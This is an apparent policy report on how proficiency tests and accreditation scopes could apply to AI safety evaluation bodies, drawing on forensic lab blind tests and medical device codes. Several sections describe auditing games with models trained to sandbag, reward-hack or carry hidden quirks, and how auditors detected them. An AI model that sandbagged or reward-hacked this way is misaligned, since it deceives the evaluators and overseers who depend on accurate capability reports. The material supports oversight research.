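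The ban conflicts slightly with the duty to treat test samples normally. Some laboratories routinely send patients' samples elsewhere to confirm an unusual result, and a technician who did the same with a test sample would break the rule. CMS can therefore impose a lighter penalty for a first referral of this kind. To discourage copying, Thompson and colleagues suggest that organisers announce that different laboratories may occasionally receive different materials in the same round. A laboratory that copied another's results would then risk reporting results for a material it had not received.

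### Blind tests

A blind test avoids most of these problems because the laboratory believes the sample is ordinary work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman et al., 2019) describes a national study from 1977 in which laboratories received some samples openly and others disguised as routine submissions. With the disguised samples, the laboratories more often missed substances that were present and more often reported substances that were absent. The study suggests that open tests make laboratories look better than they are, although instruments have improved greatly since then.

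Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, used a similar design with 50 commercial laboratories that had volunteered. They collected drug-free urine, added commonly abused drugs to some samples at the levels casual use would produce, and left others clean. They submitted samples both openly and blind. Clean samples are essential because without them, a laboratory that reported drugs in every sample would get a perfect score.

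Hundl and colleagues give the most detailed account of a blind programme, the one at the Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police. The Center's quality division, which is separate from the laboratory sections, invents suspects, addresses and case numbers, prepares the evidence and sends it through the police property room. By 2018 it aimed to add about one blind case for every 20 real ones, which meant 30 a month for seized drugs but only one a month for firearms.

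Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, the division submitted 973 blind cases. Analysts completed 901 of them, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 as tests. In 40 of the completed cases, firearms examiners knew they were checking a colleague's work but could not see the colleague's conclusions. They initially disagreed in eight of these cases and reached agreement after discussion.

This record is more reassuring for some sections than for others. Toxicologists completed 381 blind cases, and with an error rate of even 1% they would almost certainly have made at least one mistake. The firearms section completed only 25 ordinary blind cases, and examiners who got one case in ten wrong would have about a 7% chance of getting all 25 right. The standard for "satisfactory" also varied. A fingerprint analyst who found no prints could still pass by using the correct sequence of techniques,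 because nobody could be sure that the object carried any usable prints.

Blind cases can also expose mistakes that an open test would miss. In one blind drug case, the police submission form had a box ticked to request fingerprint work on the packaging. A supervisor and an analyst both overlooked it and went ahead with the drug analysis, which voided the fingerprint request. The centre added another check. An open test normally covers the analysis and would not include the police form.

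The quality division's expected answers were sometimes wrong. In one case, an analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample meant to be pure cocaine because the division had contaminated the sample while preparing it.

### Practical limits of blind tests

The hardest part was making the evidence look real. Analysts noticed handwriting that was too neat for a police officer and fired bullets that looked too clean. One recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection. Two drug analysts who worked near each other realised they had received the same substance when their charts looked almost identical. Drug analysts recognised about one in nine of their blind cases, compared with one in 30 in toxicology. Staff in the division learned to write with the wrong hand and obtained real drugs that the police were about to destroy. Analysts who correctly spotted a test won a coffee-shop gift card,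 and those who wrongly suspected one paid a dollar. The rewards helped the division make the tests more realistic, but they also made analysts more alert to possible tests.

Blind samples for toxicology cost almost $29,000 in 2018, compared with less than $2,000 for the open tests the centre bought. In most other sections, blind samples cost far less than open tests because the police supplied old evidence or staff made their own samples. Labour was the larger expense. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme needs at least two full-time employees, whom many small laboratories could not spare.

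The division could not let invented DNA profiles enter the national criminal database, so the blind DNA cases stopped before the database search. For a similar reason, it used fingerprints only in cases of property crime and other non-violent offences, and analysts searched those prints in a local database. The centre therefore learned little from the tests about its work on the most serious cases.

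A blind programme inside one laboratory also does not compare that laboratory with others. Hundl and colleagues recommend blind cases in addition to open tests. The firearms managers both prepared their section's test evidence and judged the results. An outside organiser would be more independent but would find it harder to imitate an ordinary customer. In Houston, the disguise worked only because the police let the division use their records system and submit requests in real officers' names. Testing a laboratory with only a few customers would require at least one of them to take part in the deception.

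## What would a proficiency test for AI safety evaluators look like?

AI evaluators do not yet seem to have a regular proficiency test. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends one, run by an organiser that follows ISO/IEC 17043, in which some test items are disguised as ordinary work. Researchers have planted flaws in models and had people look for them, and several governments' institutes have tested the same model and compared results. An organiser could borrow much from these exercises.

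### Games with a planted flaw

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave four teams a model with a hidden objective of reward hacking, in this case exploiting faults in the system that graded its answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's internals and training data, but the fourth could only query the model. The result therefore reflects access at least as much as skill, so a proficiency test would have to give every evaluation body the same access.

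All four teams investigated a single flawed model, so the game had no equivalent of the clean samples in a drug laboratory's proficiency test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added clean models. A model sandbags when it conceals what it can do, for example by giving wrong answers in a test of dangerous capabilities. One team trained five models. Two underperformed in at least one test, and the other three were clean, though they could have odd but harmless habits such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

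A second team, of three or four people, had 160 person-hours to decide which of the five models were sandbagging. It caught one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly accused all three clean ones, so it classified only one model correctly. Another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models helped it identify the one it had missed. Its final score was two out of five, the same as it would have got by accusing every model without testing any.

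The most useful technique in the second phase was training a model on one correct answer to a test question. This restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved clean models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and ten models, five of them from a practice game, are not enough to estimate how often evaluators catch sandbagging. Still, most of the team's mistakes were about clean models, and a test without clean models would not have revealed those mistakes.

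Games with human investigators produce few results because they take a lot of time and nobody can play again after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and listed ten suspected behaviours after each run. The list included the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58% with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts.

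The agent's success depended heavily on which flaw the model had. In ordinary chat, it noticed an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but noticed a habit of agreeing with users who were wrong in only 17. When it could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool, it noticed the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the habit of agreeing in 41. A new tool can evidently make an investigator worse at finding a flaw it used to find reliably. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. The average success rate across tools was 51% for the easiest group of models and 22% for the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

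*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a similar pattern with planted social biases. An auditing agent recovered racial bias most often, then gender bias, then age bias. It also did better on models that mentioned their bias more often (correlation 0.79). A score of six out of ten is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which flaws the organiser planted and how hard they were to find.

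### When several institutes test the same model

Governments have approached the problem from the other direction, by giving several evaluators an ordinary model and comparing their scores. Their forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which UK AISI (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, describes as a group of institutes from nine countries and the European Union. In late 2024, under its earlier name, the network had its American, British and Singaporean members test Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these scores:

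| Institute | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

Singapore at first scored the model more than six points lower in mathematics than the United States did. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the differences to how their software extracted answers from the model's text and to limits on the length of its reasoning. Nobody could have told from the scores alone that the model was equally good at mathematics in both tests.

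The reading scores differed because the institutes deliberately tried different prompts. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two used basic ones. The 9.4-point gap between the American and British scores therefore gives an idea of how far a score can fall when an evaluator puts less work into elicitation, even on a simple reading test. It is not evidence that the British team was less competent.

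For its second exercise, in early 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed in advance on the prompts for the cybersecurity tests. According to the network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this saved time and made the results easier to compare. Sharing prompts also removed much of the variation that a proficiency test would need to measure, because an exercise in which every team uses the same prompts can't show which teams are better at writing them.

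The other half of the exercise tested two models' safeguards in ten languages. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and the other institutes reviewed the answers. Japan and Australia also repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that Kenya, which reviewed the Kiswahili answers, did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. Most participants therefore showed that they could judge a model's answers, but not that they could run an evaluation.

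Even judging answers proved difficult. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the Japanese team compared its own verdicts with those of an automated grader on 400 answers from each of two models. The grader had accepted 40 of the 81 answers the team considered unacceptable from the first model, and 19 of 30 from the second. The human verdicts were also an imperfect standard, because the reviewers could see the grader's verdicts before giving their own. In South Korea, reviewers often disagreed with one another, and one changed their mind on seeing the same answer again.

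Agreement was no better in the third exercise, which tested AI agents. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that one automated grader disagreed with people in 15 to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and another in 23 to 41%. People also reached different verdicts on the same record of an agent's actions. For example, they disagreed on whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Singapore AISI (2026) cites such inconsistencies as one reason for a follow-up test with South Korea on whether agents leak sensitive data. An organiser should leave cases like these out of a proficiency test, or use only those on which a panel of experts has already agreed.

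Other well-known joint evaluations provide little evidence about whether evaluators agree. The American and British institutes ran what US AISI calls "separate but complementary tests" on OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but each used its own methods on a different set of models. The 2024 exercise with three institutes and two benchmarks remains the clearest comparison of government evaluators' scores.

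### Planted flaws and clean controls

In a proficiency test, the organiser could start by giving the evaluation body a set of models, some with a planted flaw and some without, and not revealing which are which. The evaluation body would report which models are flawed, what each flaw is and what evidence it has. The organiser knows the right answers because it trained the flaws into the models, but it has to check that the training worked.

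The organiser of a proficiency test should check that each test model actually shows the behaviour evaluators are meant to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them in an experiment. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and more often than an unmodified model by at least 20 percentage points after allowing for chance. Only seven passed. If an organiser used the other six, a good evaluation body might lose marks for correctly reporting that it had seen nothing unusual.

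Taylor and colleagues used passwords to check their sandbagging models. Each model performed normally when the prompt contained its password, so the researchers could measure its real ability. They required each sandbagging model to gain at least ten percentage points with the password in at least one test. A clean model could score at most five points below the model they had made it from.

The clean models should get a similar amount of training on harmless material, so that an evaluation body can't identify the flawed ones from traces of the training itself. Clean models may also have real faults that the organiser doesn't know about. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove their starting model's existing quirks, and they acknowledge that an investigator may report one of these instead of the planted behaviour. A referee would have to check such reports and credit any that are correct.

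The number of guesses allowed also matters. AuditBench counted a run as successful if any of ten guesses was right, which is reasonable for comparing tools but far too generous for a body whose reports may delay a product. Taylor and colleagues were stricter. Their investigators won only if they were at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, no more than 50% confident that any clean model was, and a referee found their evidence clear.

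A body could do well on all this and still be poor at measuring capabilities, because finding something odd in a model's behaviour doesn't show that the body can get a model to perform as well as it can.

### A reference model with a known ceiling

To test elicitation, the organiser could give every body the same model and a set of unpublished tasks, and ask each to get the highest legitimate score it can from the model. The organiser would first pay several expert teams to work on the tasks for much longer than a normal evaluation allows, and use their best reproducible score as the reference value. Unlike the lead content of a water sample, this value is a minimum, because another team might get more out of the model. If a body beats it, the organiser should check that the model didn't exploit a fault in the scoring before raising the reference value.

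Scores vary less than verdicts on planted flaws because each score averages many tasks. Suppose the expert teams reach 80%, repeated runs have a standard deviation of two points, and the pass mark is 75%. A body whose methods normally reach 80% would fail less than 1% of the time, and one whose methods normally reach only 70% would pass less than 1% of the time. One reference model can therefore separate these two bodies better than ten planted flaws, although it tests a narrower skill.

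The organiser needs enough attempts at each task to keep the variation that small. In the third joint exercise, British, Australian and EU evaluators ran two models ten times on each of 79 cybersecurity tasks. One model had a mix of successes and failures on 49% of the tasks, and the other on 57%. The uncertainty in the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

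The organiser would also be wise to rerun the reference model each time instead of relying on an old score. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a gap of 0.083 between two models' rates of misbehaviour that shrank to 0.002 when the researchers measured both in the same session. An earlier automated grader had also reported one kind of misbehaviour about twice as often as it should have. If the organiser's software changed between rounds, a body could appear to lose or gain skill without changing anything.

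The organiser could make the item harder by leaving a fault in the test environment, such as a missing file. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the two models in the cybersecurity tests ran into such faults in 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. A competent body should notice the fault before concluding that the model is weak.

This item does not test anything that depends on the model being new. The expert teams need weeks or months to find the reference value, so the model will always be somewhat old by the time a body sees it. A body could have excellent tools for that model but none that suit its successor.

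### A finished evaluation with planted errors

For the cheapest test item, the organiser would take someone else's complete evaluation, including its code, transcripts and draft report, and insert errors for the evaluation body to find within a few days. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a precedent, a test of how well people work with AI. In one part, software inserts errors into an AI assistant's draft and the candidate has to find them. The materials must contain every fact the candidate needs and no hint about what the examiners will mark.

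Errors that evaluators have really made would be good ones to plant. The organiser could lower the limit on the model's reasoning, or break the software that extracts its answers, as happened by accident in the 2024 mathematics test. It could also overstate the conclusions that the results support.

It could also swap two models' results. According to UK AISI's summary of the third exercise, more random sampling reduced Model F's accuracy and hardly affected Model E. In the full report by Seah and colleagues, Model E got worse and Model F did not. This looks like a slip in the summary, and it would have made a fair test question. It also illustrates a difficulty with the item, because real reports contain errors the organiser has not noticed. As with clean models, a referee has to check unexpected findings, and some of the reports should contain no planted errors.

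Finding mistakes in someone else's evaluation takes different skills from avoiding them in one's own, so a body could do well on this item with a sharp reviewer and nobody left who can build a test. But the item suits audits of a company's practices, for which planted-behaviour models are useless. The organiser could invent a company's access records, release decisions and interview notes, and hide a contradiction among them.

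### How many models, and what pass mark?

Suppose a body has the same chance, p, of finding each planted flaw, and that its successes are independent. Its chance of finding at least k out of n is the sum, for every i from k to n, of:

C(n,i) × p<sup>i</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>n−i</sup>

If a test uses four models with one flaw each, and a body must find at least three of the flaws to pass, a competent body that finds 90% of flaws passes with a probability of 4 × 0.9<sup>3</sup> × 0.1 + 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 95%. A body whose skills have declined until it finds only half of them still passes 31% of the time. With ten models and a pass mark of eight, the competent body passes 93% of the time and the weaker one only 5%.

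Adding clean models makes the test stricter. In the last column, the test includes five of them and fails any body that reports a flaw in more than one. The rates of finding flaws and of making false reports are assumptions.

| Evaluation body | Flaws found | Clean models accused | Passes with 4 flawed | Passes with 10 flawed | Passes with 10 flawed and 5 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 90% | 5% | 95% | 93% | 91% |
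| Partly decayed | 70% | 15% | 65% | 38% | 32% |
| Badly decayed | 50% | 30% | 31% | 5% | 3% |
| Accuses every model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Even the largest test would fail a competent body about one time in 11. Allowing a second attempt with new models would reduce that rate to less than 1%, but a body whose competence had partly declined would then pass 54% of the time. The test is good at detecting severe decline but rather poor at detecting the early stages.

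A single overall mark can also hide the loss of a speciality. Suppose two of the ten flaws can be found only by examining a model's internals, and the one person who could do this has left. The body now has a 10% chance of finding each of those two flaws and a 90% chance of finding each of the other eight. It would still find at least eight of the ten in about half of all tests. The organiser should therefore report results for each skill, which would fit Brundage and colleagues' suggestion that auditors' accreditation should include endorsements for particular specialities.

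The 90% figure for a competent body is optimistic by present standards. An investigator with AuditBench's best success rate, 58%, would find at least eight of ten flaws only about 14% of the time. The organiser therefore has to choose flaws that good evaluators usually find, which it can identify by testing them on a few expert teams. The test can then detect lost competence, but it can't show that anyone can find the hardest flaws, because at present nobody reliably does.

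Staff time limits the number of models a test can include. In the first phase of the sandbagging game, the investigators spent 32 person-hours on each model. At that rate, 15 models would take 480 person-hours, or a week for a team of 12. A body could spread the models over three rounds a year, or let its auditing agents do part of the work if it uses them in ordinary evaluations.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

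Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their models may be easier to audit than models whose flaws develop naturally, because narrow training leaves recognisable traces. Taylor and colleagues think their sandbagging models could be either harder or easier to audit than realistic ones. The models did not reason about what they were doing, so investigators could not catch them by reading their reasoning. But restoring their full performance may have been easier than it would be with a model that sandbags to protect a goal of its own.

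There is no complete reply to this, because measuring how often a body finds natural flaws would require knowing about the ones it has missed. But an organiser can train its models in several ways, so that a body can't pass by learning to recognise just one method. A developer could also lend an old version of a model with a natural flaw that it later found and fixed, provided it had not published the details.

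The objection matters less if the aim is to notice when a body gets worse. If a body found nine flaws last year and five this year, and the two tests were equally hard, it has probably lost some skill, whether or not the flaws were realistic. The organiser could compare the difficulty of the tests by running the same automated investigator on both. The comparison would be rough, because flaws that are hard for an automated investigator may be easy for people.

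### Leaks and ageing

An organiser can't use AuditBench itself for a real test, because its models, training data and list of behaviours are public. The same is true of the sandbagging models. Details of any new set could leak after the first round, since staff move between evaluation bodies and talk to one another. The organiser would therefore need to make new models for each round and keep them on its own computers, although bodies that examine the models' internals would still need deep access. Old sets would remain useful for training new staff.

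The items also become outdated with each generation of models. Sheshadri and colleagues based their main set on Llama 3.3 70B, which dates from 2024. The network acknowledged that the mathematics and reading benchmarks in the first joint exercise were probably too easy even then. Rebuilding the test every year on the newest open-weight model would help, but the test would still be some months behind the frontier. Only developers could plant flaws in their strongest closed models. The organiser would also have to repeat a few old items each year to tell whether a fall in scores came from harder models or weaker evaluators, and repeated items could leak.

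### Models whose true capabilities nobody knows

Experts need months to establish a reference value for a model, so a model released last week has none, yet this is when an authority most needs the evaluator to be right. Several bodies could test the new model separately, and the organiser could treat the highest valid score as a provisional minimum for the model's capability. A body whose score is far below that minimum has probably failed to bring out what the model can do. If all the bodies fall short by the same amount, comparing their scores will not reveal the shortfall.

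Six months after a release, developers, researchers and ordinary users will often have discovered more of what the model can do, and an organiser could compare these discoveries with each body's original report. Some will depend on tools that didn't exist when the body did its evaluation, so it would be fair to count only those the body could have made. This would be the most realistic check, but its results would arrive after the decision to release the model.

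A body may also score low because the developer gave it too little access or time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often get limited access and little time, which makes them more likely to miss dangerous capabilities. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Bodies' scores from tests on new models are comparable only if the bodies had the same access for the same length of time. Charnock and colleagues also note that repeating an evaluation requires continued access to the same version of a model, which developers may replace.

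### Blind tests need developers' help

An evaluation body would immediately recognise most tests disguised as real work. The AuditBench models identify themselves as PRISM-4 from Nexus Research, a company that does not exist. The body's real clients are a few developers whose staff and ways of providing access it already knows. A blind test would therefore depend on a developer willing to submit a model with planted behaviour as if it were a forthcoming release, just as the Houston laboratory's blind programme depended on the police.

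Developers can cooperate on sensitive tests when they want to. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic temporarily relaxed some safeguards so that each could test the other's models, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* A blind test would require more from a developer, which would have to train a flawed version of its own model, deceive a contractor, and make sure that nobody mistook the resulting report for a real warning. The developer would also learn which evaluators miss flaws, and might prefer to hire them. An authority could make participation compulsory and keep the results from the developer, but the developer could still work them out by comparing the evaluation body's report with the flaws it had planted.

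Partly disguising the test is more practical for now. With one manager's agreement, the organiser could add a few altered transcripts to those that the body's staff review during an ordinary evaluation. This would test how attentive staff are in their everyday work, without any help from a developer. It would not test whether they can investigate a new model from the beginning. An open test is the only realistic way to do that until a developer agrees to take part.

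## How can a body be kept within the work it was assessed for?

A good proficiency test result is evidence only about the kind of work tested. An evaluation body that finds planted flaws in chatbots may be unable to measure what an agent could do to a company's network. Accreditation bodies and designating authorities set this limit in a scope, which states the work a body was assessed for. They know how to write a scope for a new test method or type of product, but have more trouble when a product changes but keeps its name.

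### Fixed and flexible scopes

A laboratory's scope combines its field of activity, the product or object it tests and the methods it uses, according to the *Guideline for the Formulation of Scopes of Accreditation for Laboratories* (2010) from ILAC, the former international association of laboratory accreditors. In a 2024 edition, ILAC called the description and assessment of the scope the core of the accreditation process.

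A fixed scope lists every activity separately. If a laboratory is accredited to measure 11 named pesticides in soil and a customer asks about a twelfth, the laboratory must apply for an extension and wait for the accreditation body to approve it. EA (2023), the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, acknowledges that the wait can make a laboratory miss a customer's deadline.

A flexible scope might instead cover "pesticides in soil" by a particular technique, so the laboratory could add the twelfth pesticide itself. UKAS (2019) gives almost this example, along with one of a laboratory that tests how well pipes resist pressure and wants to test the fittings between them. But UKAS does not let a laboratory use its flexibility to introduce a new analytical technique, because the laboratory has not yet shown that it can use the technique. EA also forbids a body from moving into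 a field with a different accreditation standard, for example from testing products to certifying them.

The accreditation certificate then states the limits, and the laboratory keeps a separate list of what it currently does within them. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, began a project in August 2024 to standardise these lists for some testing laboratories. Its *Flexible scopes* gives lower costs and clearer certificates as the main advantages. Under EA's rules, national accreditation bodies need not offer flexible scopes, but they must treat reports issued under one as equally reliable. An accredited body must not advertise its flexible scope as a sign of greater competence.

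### What a body needs before it gets flexibility

BELAC, Belgium's accreditation body, normally grants a flexible scope only to an organisation that already has a fixed scope in the same field (*Accreditation certificate and corresponding scope of accreditation*, 2025). UKAS may also start a new applicant on a fixed scope and review several of its changes before letting it make them on its own.

EA's main requirement is a written process for adding an activity. For the twelfth pesticide, it might work like this:

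1. Staff check that the request falls within the limits, and tell the customer that they cannot issue an accredited report yet.
2. They make sure they have the equipment and qualified people.
3. They adapt the method and validate it, for example by adding known amounts of the pesticide to clean soil and checking how much they recover.
4. A person with the authority to approve new methods reviews the evidence.
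5. The laboratory adds the pesticide to its list and can start issuing accredited reports.

If the validation fails, the laboratory must find out why, tell the customer and consider whether its limits are too wide. Anyone may ask to see the list, unless there is a good reason to keep it confidential. UKAS also wants to be told "at the earliest opportunity" when the people who develop, validate or approve methods change. The same rule would be sensible for AI evaluation bodies, since a small body that loses one such person could be left with a flexible scope that nobody there can use safely.

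The accreditation body checks this afterwards by examining a sample of the additions. EA expects it to look at real cases, including the validation records and the training of the people involved. UKAS can also ask for the records of any addition between visits. BELAC normally lets an unused entry stay on the list for up to three years after the accredited body last did the work.

An assessor who checks only a sample of a body's methods can miss bad ones. If a body has added 20 methods, three of them bad, and an assessor picks five at random, there is about a 40% chance that the assessor will see none of the bad ones. The body may have been issuing accredited reports using the bad methods for months. EA therefore tells accreditation bodies to weigh the risks before granting flexibility, including how stable the technical staff are and how well the accreditation body itself knows the field.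 It warns that in new and emerging activities "the competency requirements may not yet be fully known". AI evaluation is one of these activities, so flexibility is hard to grant safely there, even though the field needs it more than any other.

Some work may not suit a flexible scope. According to slides from EPPO, the plant protection organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean, European accreditation bodies said that when a diagnostic laboratory identifies an unknown plant pest, it relies on expertise that a flexible scope cannot deal with, and that this work is outside ISO/IEC 17025 altogether. A laboratory that can validate a test for one named virus still cannot list in advance everything that might be killing a plant. An investigator looking for unknown flaws in a model has a similar problem. A flexible scope should work better for measuring a defined capability, such as the ability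 to break into a practice network.

### Device codes and the people behind them

The European Union ties what a medical device body may assess more closely to the body's staff. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/2185* (2017) divides devices into coded types, and each notified body's designation specifies the codes it may assess. MDCG, a group of member states' representatives, gives guidance on using the codes in its *Explanatory note on MDR codes* (2019).

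| Codes | What they describe | Number per device | Staff they help to select |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDA, MDN | Design and purpose of powered (MDA) or unpowered (MDN) devices | Exactly one | Reviewers of the technical file |
| MDS | Special characteristics, such as sterility or software | None to several | Mainly reviewers of the technical file |
| MDT | Production technologies, such as metal processing | One to several | Auditors who visit the factory |

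An infusion pump, for example, gets code MDA 0306 for devices that put substances into the body and MDS 1009 because software controls it. It would probably also get MDT 2010 for its electronic components. Before accepting the manufacturer's application, the notified body must check that its designation covers the pump and that it has suitable people available.

When two purpose codes fit, the body normally chooses the one higher on the list, because the codes that require the most specialised technical knowledge come first. It may choose the lower one if other staff would be better suited to the assessment. MDCG's example is a machine that heats and cools blood during heart surgery. The code for heating and cooling comes first, but people with experience of circulating blood outside the patient understand the main risks better, so the body uses their code and records its reasons.

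An authority can also narrow a code with conditions. MDCG rejects the condition "heart valves" because it could mean either only heart valves or everything except them. It also rejects "excluding class III devices" (the highest risk class) because a risk class does not describe what the staff know. "Including only orthopaedic plates and screws" is better because an authority can compare it with the reviewers' experience. For the same reason, a condition that excluded "high-risk models" from an AI evaluator's scope would be less useful than one that excluded models working in teams.

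Under MDCG's *Questions and answers* (2025), a notified body should have at least one authorised person for each code and role when it submits its application, and two by its re-assessment. As a guideline, reviewers whose only experience is from working in notified bodies should have completed at least five full technical file reviews in the relevant code over at least two years. A body therefore has to find or train someone for a new code before asking the authority to add that code to its scope.

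This makes extensions slow, but it ensures that each code means someone at the body has done that kind of work. When the current regulations replaced the older directives, the body also had to reauthorise all its reviewers, though it could count their previous experience.

### Work outside the scope

If a body misuses its flexible scope, UKAS can suspend the activity concerned, withdraw the body's flexibility or suspend its whole accreditation. The body must also write to every customer directly affected, admit that the earlier reports were outside its scope and explain why. BELAC requires a body that has wrongly claimed accreditation to revoke the reports or certificates. If the laboratory in the earlier example reported its results for the twelfth pesticide as accredited without validating the method, farmers who relied on them might have to pay for new tests.

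Neither the British nor the Belgian provisions require a public notice in such cases, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often they occur. That may not matter much for soil tests, whose readers are mostly the customers. But an AI evaluator's customer is usually the developer, which may be happy with a reassuring report that the evaluator was not competent to write. A correction would have to reach the authority and the public as well, ideally before the developer released the model.

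### When the product changes but the words do not

Accreditation bodies have a way to deal with new editions of a written method. BELAC normally leaves version numbers out of the scope and assumes an entry refers to the latest version. The accredited body must work out what has changed, plan the switch and keep records, which the assessors discuss at their next assessment. If the new version changes the scope, the accredited body must tell BELAC immediately.

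This works because a published new edition gives the body a definite change to examine. A new AI model comes with no new edition of the evaluation method, so scope drift can go unnoticed. An entry for "cyber capability evaluation" covers both putting questions to a chat model and testing agents that attack a network for days. The entry doesn't have to be edited when the work changes, so nobody has to check whether the body can do the new work.

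Medical software shows how broad an entry can become. MDCG assigns all stand-alone software to code MDA 0315, which the Commission describes only as "Software". MDCG's only example is a system for planning radiotherapy. No code on the medical device list mentions AI. The code would therefore cover both a program that calculates radiation doses with known formulas and a neural network that looks for tumours in scans. A reviewer of the neural network would need to ask which patients' scans the developer had used for training, and whether the results hold for scans from another hospital's scanner. Someone who had reviewed five dose calculators might never have had to ask either question.

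MDCG admits that its codes "may be very broad". For a broad code, it therefore requires that a reviewer have assessed several different devices or receive only a limited authorisation, and that whoever authorises the reviewer make sure the reviewer's knowledge is up to date. A careful body would therefore not assign its expert on dose calculators to review a neural network. But a manufacturer that looks only at the code can't tell whether a notified body has AI expertise, because a body with several machine learning specialists and one with none can both be designated for "Software".

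The European Union's AI Act is more specific. An amending regulation of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk AI systems. The list, in ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XIV*, has separate codes for systems that process images, systems that process text, and generative AI. It puts "Agentic AI" under a code for emerging technologies that no other code covers. This seems to create an overlap, because most current agents use general-purpose models, and systems based on those models already have a code. An authority could reasonably place the same agent under either code.

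The Commission can add, remove or move codes in light of technical progress, which should be quicker than amending the Act. However, the codes describe technology and product type, not capability, so the code for generative AI would fit a 2023 chatbot and today's strongest system equally well. The amended Act also lets bodies already designated under other product laws, such as those on medical devices, use their existing documents to speed up their application. This avoids repeated paperwork, which is useful as long as the authority does not treat experience with "Software" as experience with machine learning.

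### A scope entry with an upper limit

Calibration laboratories already have an upper limit in their accreditation scopes. PAB, the Philippine accreditation body, explains that a calibration scope typically gives the quantity measured, the range and the smallest uncertainty the laboratory can achieve. A laboratory accredited to calibrate thermometers between 0 and 100°C would not be accredited to calibrate a furnace thermometer at 800°C.

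An AI evaluator's entry could have five fields: risk area, method, access level, kind of system and upper capability range. The access level could be one of the three that Charnock and colleagues distinguish. With black-box access, evaluators can only query the model and read its output, sometimes including its reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited information from inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets evaluators examine all of the model's internal activity and train it further. A body that has only worked with black-box access may have no staff who can use the other two kinds.

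The entry and both models in this table are invented.

| Field | Entry in the scope | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk area | Attacks on company computer networks | Inside | Inside |
| Method | Automated agent tasks in practice networks | Inside | Inside |
| Access level | Black-box, with safeguards switched off | Inside | Inside |
| Kind of system | One agent, working alone for up to a day | Inside | Outside: ten agents working together for four days |
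| Upper capability range | Time horizon of up to 12 hours | Inside: solves 7 of the 20 hardest tasks | Outside: solves 19 of the 20 hardest tasks |

Suppose each of the 20 hardest tasks takes a human specialist 12 hours. A model that solves more than half of them then has a time horizon beyond the body's range. Rearranging METR's curve gives an estimate of the horizon from these tasks alone:

h = 12 × (p / (1 − p))<sup>1/b</sup>

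Here p is the share of the 20 tasks that the model solves, and b is again the steepness of the curve. If b is 1, Model A has a horizon of about 6.5 hours and Model B has one of 228 hours. Model B's horizon would be 108 hours if it had failed one more task, and would have no upper limit if it had solved all 20. Any precise figure for Model B would be a guess, because a single task changes the result this much and the body has never tested whether b stays the same for such long tasks.

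The body can still report that Model B solves nearly all the 12-hour tasks, and an authority would want to know this quickly. But it cannot assure anyone that the model is incapable of a harder attack. A rule against all reports outside the scope would therefore suppress useful warnings. It would be better to let the body publish its findings, marked as outside its validated range, and forbid it to draw conclusions about what the model cannot do.

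The body can check most of the fields before it accepts the job, as notified bodies do with device codes. But it may not find out that a model exceeds the capability range until it has run the tests, so it needs to check the scope again before it writes the report.

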